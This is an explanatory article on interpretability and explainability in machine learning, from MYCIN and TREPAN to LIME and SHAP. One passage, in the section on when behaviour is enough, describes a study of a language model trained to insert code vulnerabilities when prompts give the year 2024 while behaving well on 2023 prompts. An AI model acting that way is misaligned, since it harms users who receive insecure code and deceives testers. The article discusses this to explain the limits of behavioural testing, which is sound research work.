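# Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning: Two Goals, and the Dispute over Anthropomorphism

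## Two questions about a trained model

Interpretability and explainability are overlapping names for the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a risk score. Engineers set the parameters indirectly, by writing a training procedure that compares the model's outputs with examples and shifts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs fit. The resulting model is usually written f_θ: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y the set of possible outputs and θ the parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

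One can ask how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs, or how the model computes those outputs. A behavioural explanation answers the first question and leaves the second open. A mechanistic explanation answers the second by describing the model's internal parts and steps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds a requirement from the philosophy of science that a mechanistic explanation identify the parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation that makes them produce the behaviour together.

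Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, so a reader has to check which of the two questions each writer means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the words interchangeably. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) counts a model as interpretable if it shows some link between inputs and outputs or if its mechanism is obvious, so the word covers both questions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the words by audience, with explainability for ordinary users and interpretability for theorists. He then divides interpretability into behavioural and mechanistic kinds. Standards bodies and legislators have added their own conflicting definitions.

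### Why reading the parameters is not enough

A neural network small enough to print shows the problem. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, which are intermediate steps between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the two products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus another constant. The nine parameters, with weights first and then the constant, are: 1, 1, 0 for the first hidden unit; 1, 1, −1 for the second; and 1, −2, 0 for the output.

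Few people could look at those nine numbers and see what the network does. Working through the four possible inputs shows that it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR). The rule comes from the way all nine parameters combine, and no single parameter contains it.

In this case, a minute of arithmetic closes the gap. Language models are harder to understand, partly because of their size. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A network can also spread one piece of information over many units, and a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

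A "black box" is a model whose internal computation is hidden, or visible but not understood. A company that offers a model only through a web interface hides the computation. It could reveal the computation by publishing the model's parameters, but people would still not understand it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the term to any model whose operations people cannot easily interpret by inspecting it, which they say includes all but the very simplest neural networks.

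### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose two programmers each write a program for XOR. The first program computes x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. The second stores a table of the four pairs of bits and their answers, finds the pair nearest to the input, and returns its answer.

| Input (x1, x2) | Formula program | Lookup program |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
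| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | −4 | 0 |

On bits, both programs have the same behavioural explanation, that the output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, but their mechanistic explanations have almost nothing in common. On the input (2, 0), the formula gives 2 + 0 − 0 = 2, while the lookup program returns 1 because the nearest row is (1, 0). (The nine-parameter network gives 0.) None of these answers is a mistake, since XOR is defined only on bits. Someone who has read the code can work out what either program will do with (2, 0) without running it, but someone who has seen only the four tests on bits cannot predict it.

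Knowing the mechanism also helps with repairs. Suppose the owner wants to change the answer for (0, 1) to 0 and keep the answers for all other bit inputs the same. In the lookup program, the owner only has to overwrite one row. In the formula, deleting the x2 term fixes (0, 1) but also changes the answer for (1, 1) to −1, so the owner has to change the 2 to a 1 as well.

Trained networks differ in the same way. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to output whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd, which for two bits is XOR. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of a chosen set of hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied activity. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

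An unusual input will not always expose such a difference. He and colleagues also built two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without. For every input, the two networks' outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them, so no number of input–output trials at that moment can tell the networks apart. Recording from one interior unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

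### When behaviour is enough

If the inputs are bits, four tests cover everything either XOR program can do, and a user who only wants correct answers has no reason to read the code. Many questions about large models are also only about behaviour, such as whether last week's update broke something that used to work. Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural methods for such checks, and for monitoring and triage, because they are fast and need few resources.

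Few models can be tested exhaustively, though. Thirty yes-or-no inputs already make more than a billion combinations, and a language model accepts any text. A tester sees the model's outputs on a finite sample of X and has to extrapolate to the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that shows how this extrapolation can fail. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would see nothing wrong. The year 2024 corresponds to the input (2, 0). Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour. Later researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity that detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, although detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

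The case for studying a model's mechanism is therefore strongest when someone has to show that the model lacks a capability, or guarantee how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Tests can reveal a capability, but they can't rule one out unless they cover every possible input. However, mechanistic work takes a great deal of computing and researchers' time, and it often yields only a partial account. Barez and colleagues also warn that even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour.

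### One decision or the whole model

An explanation can cover a single output or everything the model does, and this choice is independent of the choice between behaviour and mechanism. The lookup program has all four combinations:

| | The decision on (1, 0) | The whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The output is 1; with x1 = 0 it would have been 0. | On bits, the output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. |
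| Mechanistic | The program found the row (1, 0) at distance zero and returned the 1 stored there. | The program measures the distance from the input to each of four stored rows and returns the answer in the nearest. |

Research methods fall into all four cells too. Davies and Khakzar describe two common behavioural explanations of single outputs. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change in the input to change the output. Benchmark results describe behaviour across many inputs. On the mechanistic side, Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a language model's computation explain how it produced one specific token (a word or part of one). Work on internals therefore doesn't automatically explain the model as a whole.

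In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues tried to understand whole models, though very small ones. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock face with 59 hours. Some networks placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles, a method the researchers call the Clock. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and determined which slice of the circle that midpoint fell in, a method the researchers call the Pizza.

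Some of the evidence was behavioural. A network gives every candidate answer a score, and under the Pizza method, but not the Clock method, the right answer's score drops when the midpoint lies close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in a suspected Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp opposition between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading at best, because behavioural data help researchers work out which mechanisms to look for. The two questions are still distinct, since the researchers wanted to know the network's method and used its scores as evidence.

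### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation that the lookup program adds its inputs and subtracts twice their product would be unfaithful, because the program does neither, even though no test on bits would contradict it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They describe a hypothetical system whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

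Researchers also cannot measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, many of which assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. The two XOR programs are a counterexample when their inputs are bits.

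*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two corresponding kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. The false story about the lookup program is behaviourally faithful on bits but not explanatorily faithful. A behavioural explanation makes no claim about steps, so it only has to get the dependence of outputs on inputs right.

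Even with full access to a model's internals, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then searched exhaustively for mechanistic explanations of it. They found many sub-networks that computed XOR without error on their own, and several consistent ways to read the units of a given sub-network as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network, and the results agreed perfectly for both.

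There is still a fact about what the network computes, since its parameters fix every step, but several simplified descriptions of those steps can pass the tests researchers currently use. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether to look for stricter tests or to settle for any description that supports prediction and control. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to give up the search for a perfectly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies, and to ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

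### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as reasons, beliefs or feelings, to something that is not human. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes how people like an explanation that highlights the object in a photograph because they assume the image classifier identifies the object much as they do, when it may be relying on background pixels.

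Anthropocentrism means using human abilities or concepts as the standard for judging other systems. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) discusses one example, which is assessing a machine's intelligence with human performance as the only reference point. A person can do that while denying that the machine has a mind.

The charge that interpretability is an anthropomorphic notion takes three forms, and the word "anthropomorphic" fits some of them better than others.

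- Researchers define the goal by what humans can understand, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) does in describing interpretability as the level at which a model "makes sense for a human observer".
- People ask machines for reasons as they would ask one another, and *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) warns that the explanations then lead them to credit the machine with a human-like mind.
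- Researchers describe model internals in human concepts, so that, as Pierucci and colleagues object, they mostly look for categories that people already have, such as truthfulness, refusal or deception.

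## 1970s to 1990s: programs that explain their rules, and rules extracted from networks

Expert systems, which researchers built from the 1970s onward, gave specialist advice by applying rules that human experts had supplied. Because people had written every rule and could read it, they could easily produce a mechanistic explanation of any piece of advice without reverse-engineering the system. But users wanted a reason to believe that the advice was good, and a mechanistic explanation often did not give them one.

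### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. Under Rule 009, a typical example of its rules, if an organism's Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if both conditions definitely hold.

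MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as finding an organism's identity. Its rule interpreter looked up the rules for inferring that identity and checked their conditions. When a condition depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the interpreter looked for rules to infer it or prompted the user for it. MYCIN recorded the process in a "history tree", which held each goal, the rules it had tried and whether each rule had succeeded, with each subgoal below the rule that required it.

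*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a user inspects this tree. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, including the organism's Gram stain and shape, then prints Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one level up the tree, to the goal of identifying the organism and the rule that needs its category. The user can also move down the tree with HOW. When asked how it established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027. When asked the same about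 the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN could easily translate its rules into English because the programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and had written an English template with blanks for each function. It could also translate a new rule made from the same functions without the programmers writing any new text.

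These answers are mechanistic explanations of single decisions. They are faithful almost by construction, because MYCIN generated them from the rules and records that had produced its advice. The explanation routines could translate the rules but not read the rule interpreter's code, so the programmers had written their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations would have become unfaithful.

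Scott and colleagues wrote that a system such as MYCIN need not imitate human reasoning, and they did not claim that MYCIN did. They required only that it use the same or similar knowledge as an expert to reach the same or similar answers.

### What the rules left out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

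One of MYCIN's rules barred prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule and that the patient was, say, six, but it could not explain why age mattered. When a user typed WHY, the program treated it as a request for the rule that used a fact and the goal that the rule served.

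The rules also didn't record why MYCIN checked things in a particular order. Rule 543, which links steroid treatment to certain causes of meningitis, checks whether the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial. The rule's author chose that order for a reason, but MYCIN stored only the order. Sometimes the order was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected when somebody had typed them in. It could therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids just because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. If a student asked why the questions came in that order, a faithful answer would cite only the rule numbers.

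When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or produced slow and tentative rationalisations. He concluded that experts skip steps that stay the same from case to case when they reason, not just when they write rules down. A justification of the tetracycline rule is therefore a record of neither what the expert thought nor what MYCIN computed.

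A justification also has no obvious stopping point. The tetracycline explanation can continue into chemical bonding, and Clancey argued that the right depth depends on the listener's purpose and prior knowledge. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. He also noted that an explanation can help a student without being true. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited the story, but it was still a good way to remember the association.

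Clancey's remedy was to connect each rule to a general account of how infections happen, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. He describes a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. For the rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, it printed the explanation that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. Clancey did not think MYCIN should diagnose patients by reasoning through these steps, because a physician usually can't confirm them directly and often infers the organism's route from the diagnosis.

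A user who typed WHY could therefore be asking what led the program to its advice or what made that advice medically sound. MYCIN's trace answered the first question. Even a complete description of MYCIN's computation would not answer the second, because MYCIN computed nothing about teeth. Answering the second requires a justification, which is neither a behavioural nor a mechanistic explanation of the program.

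In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that researchers in the 1970s had regarded such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He had come to see them as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### Keeping the reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same problem in a program that advised on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. When an older version of the program requested the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This accurately described what the program was doing but didn't explain why calcium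 matters to someone taking digitalis.

More detailed traces could be less helpful. When a patient had myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the older program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The programmer needed those steps for record-keeping, but a physician wanted to know that the program was about to lower the dose, which the trace indicated only indirectly.

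In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and raise questions as they went. Some asked how it calculated a quantity, which a translation of the code could answer. Others were unsure what the program's questions meant; one did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stably abnormal. Still others wanted a justification, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer that question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

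He compared an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knows the reasons for each step but leaves them out of the code, because the program runs correctly without them. Programmers could attach prepared explanations to each part of the program, but someone could then change the code without updating the explanation.

Swartout solved this by having another program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from the goal "Administer Digitalis" and repeatedly divided goals into more specific ones until it reached basic operations. It drew on two separate stores of knowledge. The *domain model* held causal facts, for example that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm. The *domain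 principles* held methods, such as checking for any finding that worsens a drug's dangerous effect and reducing the dose if it is present.

To write the part of the advisor that anticipates poisoning, XPLAIN searched the causal facts for findings that fitted this principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a check for each, and saved the facts behind each check. When the finished advisor asked for the potassium level and a user typed "why?", it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both have this effect on the heart, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user typed "why?" again when asked for the calcium level, the advisor gave a shorter answer that pointed out the parallel with potassium.

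XPLAIN's justifications were faithful in an unusual sense, because they recorded how the advisor had come to contain a step as well as reporting that it had performed the step. They were still only as sound as the facts and principles that people had supplied, and XPLAIN did not try to clear up misunderstandings about terms such as "stable". The method also required a program whose writer had a reason for every step. A neural network has no such writer, and its training procedure records no medical reason for any parameter.

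### Mental words for programs

In 1975 Clancey labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". He later called the label somewhat fatuous and suggested that it should have named the three physicians whose knowledge the researchers had represented. MYCIN's dialogue used similar language. The program printed sentences such as "I used rule189 to conclude", and users could ask why it did not "think" that a culture came from urine.

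In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the names that programmers gave to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott proposed calling it something like G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, a well-known early program, should have been named for its search method, because its actual name had caused much needless excitement.

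The test is easy to apply to MYCIN, whose rules use a function called CONCLUDE. If the function were renamed G0034, it would still store a value for some property of the patient or organism, along with a certainty factor. That description explains the function's role in the program. Whether storing a value this way amounts to concluding something is a separate question, which the original name makes easy to overlook. Scott and colleagues showed some of McDermott's caution by putting "understand" in quotation marks when they described how MYCIN matched a user's question against about 50 patterns.

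John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defended describing machines in mental terms in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. His simplest example was a thermostat, which can be described as believing the room is too cold, too hot or all right. People can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and McCarthy expected such ascriptions to be most useful for systems whose structure people know only incompletely.

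The philosopher Daniel Dennett had developed a similar view in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he called the approach the "intentional stance". One could in principle predict a chess program's next move by calculating the physics of the computer or working through the code. It is usually far easier to assume that the program wants to win, has information about the board, and will choose a sensible move given both. For Dennett, treating a system this way is justified if doing so successfully predicts its behavior, however the system works inside.

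Dennett also gave an example of how little such a prediction reveals about mechanism. A designer of chess programs complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But no part of the program represented anything like a rule to get the queen out early, and the tendency came from its other workings.

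Much of the apparent disagreement comes from applying mental words to different things. Dennett's stance supports using them to explain the behaviour of a whole system. McDermott objected to giving a component a mental name and treating the name as an account of what the component does, and predicting chess moves successfully does not answer that objection. McCarthy's position is closer to the dispute, because he hoped that talk of beliefs would also help people understand a machine's structure and repair it. To do that, such talk has to fit the machine's parts as well as its behaviour. Similar arguments returned when programs began to make decisions about people and those people asked for reasons.

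### Learned descriptions that an expert might write

Meanwhile, other researchers were writing programs that learned rules from examples instead of taking them from experts. They had to decide what form a learned rule should take, a question MYCIN's builders had not faced. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, answered with what became known as the comprehensibility postulate. As the 2019 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* quotes it, the results should be symbolic descriptions, "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same material. Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that one can put directly into natural language.

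The postulate defines a good result partly by a human standard, so an accurate rule fails if it is unlike anything an expert would write. For XOR, "exactly one input is 1" and the small network's list of nine parameters are both correct descriptions, but only the first satisfies the postulate.

Michalski's requirement is anthropocentric, because human experts supply the standard, but it is not anthropomorphic. It applies to the rule the program produces, so the program can search for that rule in any way, and nobody has to suppose that it has beliefs or reasons as an expert does.

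The standard has a practical basis, because people who have to check a learned rule, combine it with what they already know or teach it to somebody else need it in a form they can use. The drawback is that a program would be judged worse for finding a real regularity that experts have no concepts for.

A rule can also meet the standard without justifying its advice. MYCIN's tetracycline rule came from human experts and translates into one plain English sentence, so it resembles an expert's description about as closely as a rule can, but Clancey's students could not learn from it why the advice was right.

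### TREPAN: a tree that imitates a network

Neural networks fall well short of Michalski's standard. Craven and Shavlik (1995) tried to meet it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* with TREPAN, an algorithm that produces a decision tree imitating a trained network. A decision tree is a sequence of tests on the input, in which each result leads to another test or to a final classification. The central idea, which Craven (1996) describes in his doctoral thesis, is to treat extracting a readable model from a network as a learning task, in which TREPAN learns from the network's outputs.

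TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's own classifications, because the aim is to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes. It then grows a decision tree one test at a time. A test can check one input or several together, in the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold".

Ordinary tree-learning methods run short of data because each test divides the examples into smaller groups, leaving very few for the lower parts of the tree. TREPAN generates additional inputs that resemble the training data and satisfy all the tests leading to the current point in the tree, then has the network classify them.

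It also has a rule for deciding where to add the next test. For each unfinished branch *n*, it calculates

priority(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one branch and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. The branch's priority is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. Another branch that receives only 10% of inputs, with 60% agreement, has a priority of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so TREPAN extends that one first. It stops extending a branch when the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same classification, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

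Craven and Shavlik assessed the finished tree's fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility separately. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree, and accuracy is the share on which the tree is right. A tree with imperfect fidelity can still be more accurate than the network. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 cases into two classes and gets 900 right, and a tree agrees with it on 950, for a fidelity of 95%. The tree is right on 850 cases if all 50 disagreements fall on cases the network got right, and on 950 if they all fall on the network's errors.

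A more comprehensible tree often has lower fidelity to the network it imitates. A tree with a single test is easy to read but will usually imitate a complicated network poorly. Adding tests can improve the imitation but eventually makes the tree impossible to follow. Researchers have usually measured comprehensibility by size, for example by counting a tree's tests, because comprehensibility is otherwise hard to quantify. Later surveys found that such counts correspond poorly to how comprehensible readers find a tree.

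High fidelity also doesn't show how a network computes its outputs. TREPAN uses only outputs, so it could extract the same tree from the XOR network and from the lookup program. That tree would test whether at least one input is 1 and, if so, whether both are. The tree is a surrogate model and gives a behavioural explanation, although its sequence of tests is easy to mistake for the network's own steps. Surrogate models became popular again after 2015, often fitted to a network's behaviour near a single input instead of across all inputs.

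In *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN to extract a decision tree from a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree was comprehensible and predicted as accurately as the network. For a forecaster, this is more useful than a good explanation of the network, since the forecaster could use the tree in place of the network.

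## 2015 to 2018: explaining the outputs of black boxes

By the mid-2010s, the most accurate models for large datasets were often deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of hidden units, or ensembles, which combine many smaller models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) pointed out that even experts struggled to interpret these models. Deep networks contain no rules like the ones MYCIN's programmers could print to show what was behind a piece of advice.

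High accuracy on test data did not show that a model could be trusted, because test data can share the flaws of training data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome to be predicted. A model that relied on the ID numbers would do well in testing and fail on new patients. This reliance would be very hard to notice from the predictions alone, but easy to spot in a list of the inputs behind each prediction.

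DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its aim as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust, which means distrusting them when they are likely to be wrong. Gunning's slides for the November 2017 programme update, also titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, list six questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" Testing can largely answer the question about failure, but "Why did you do that?" is as ambiguous as a user's WHY was in MYCIN.

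The slides also describe a future image classifier that outputs "This is a cat" and lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws as the explanation. Many users would find that explanation plausible whether or not it was faithful.

DARPA's teams pursued three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn explainable features, training more structured models, and treating any model as a black box and inferring an explainable model from it. TREPAN had already used the black-box strategy to imitate whole networks. LIME and SHAP, which made the strategy popular again, instead explain one output at a time.

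### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. A complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole, but near a single input a much simpler model may imitate it well. For a text classifier, LIME works as follows:

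1. Represent the text as a list of its words, each marked present or absent, even if the classifier itself uses something less readable.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original text.
5. Choose a small number of words, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of those words.

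The linear model is a surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on a word means that deleting the word tends to lower the classifier's score. For images, LIME does the same with patches of similar pixels, which it greys out instead of deleting.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation ξ of an input *x* as

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ].

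Here *f* is the model, *G* is a family of simple models, and "argmin" picks the member *g* that makes the bracket smallest. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text it is infinite if *g* uses more than a chosen number of words, which rules such models out. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

L = Σ π_x(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π_x(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, with *z*′ the present-or-absent version of each. D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The user has to choose D, σ and the representation, and a poor choice can hide what the model relies on. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

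"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on models simple enough that the words used in each prediction were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This tested whether LIME finds the right inputs, but not whether its explanations show how the model combines them.

Their other experiments tested whether explanations help people. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them labelled "Atheism". On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers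 with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world after seeing explanations from both. A cruder method of finding influential words also helped them, though less than LIME did.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may have caused part of the change, but probably not most of it.

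### The slope of a product

A model with two inputs shows what kind of answer a local fit gives. Let *f*(x1, x2) = x1·x2 be a shop's revenue, where x1 is the price of an item and x2 is the number sold. At (2, 3), the output is 6.

LIME as described above switches inputs on and off. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse a variant for numerical inputs, which draws samples from a bell curve centred on the input and fits a linear model to them. Four samples placed symmetrically around (2, 3) are enough to see the result:

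| Sample (x1, x2) | Model's output | Linear surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 11 |

All four are equally far from (2, 3), so weighting by closeness makes no difference. Raising x1 from 1 to 3 raises the average output from 3 to 9, or 3 per unit. Raising x2 from 2 to 4 raises it from 4 to 8, or 2 per unit. The best-fitting linear model is therefore 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6, and the explanation consists of the weights 3 and 2.

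Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough samples these weights converge to the average gradient of the model around the input. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For x1·x2 it is (x2, x1), which averages (3, 2) around the point (2, 3) however widely the samples spread. For some other models, the spread changes the weights. For *f*(x) = x³ at x = 1, very close samples give a weight of 3, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gives 6. Each weight is correct for the size of neighbourhood sampled.

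### SHAP: dividing an output among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee based their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. The inputs take the place of the members, and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

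F is the set of all inputs, S is any subset of F that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are available. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The second is the change in output from adding *i* to S. One can get the same number by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when *i* is added.

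For x1·x2 at (2, 3), let an unavailable input be 0. There are two orders. If x1 arrives first, the output stays at 0, because 2·0 = 0, and then x2 raises it to 6. If x2 arrives first, the output again stays at 0 and x1 raises it to 6. So

φ_1 = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(6 − 0) = 3, and φ_2 = 3 by the same sum.

The choice of 0 affects the answer. If an unavailable input is 1 instead, the output starts at 1, and the formula gives

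φ_1 = ½·(2 − 1) + ½·(6 − 3) = 2, and φ_2 = ½·(3 − 1) + ½·(6 − 2) = 3.

Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's expected output given the known inputs, averaging over the others' possible values instead of setting them to a fixed baseline. If x1 and x2 are independent and each averages 0, this gives the same 3 and 3 as the baseline (0, 0).

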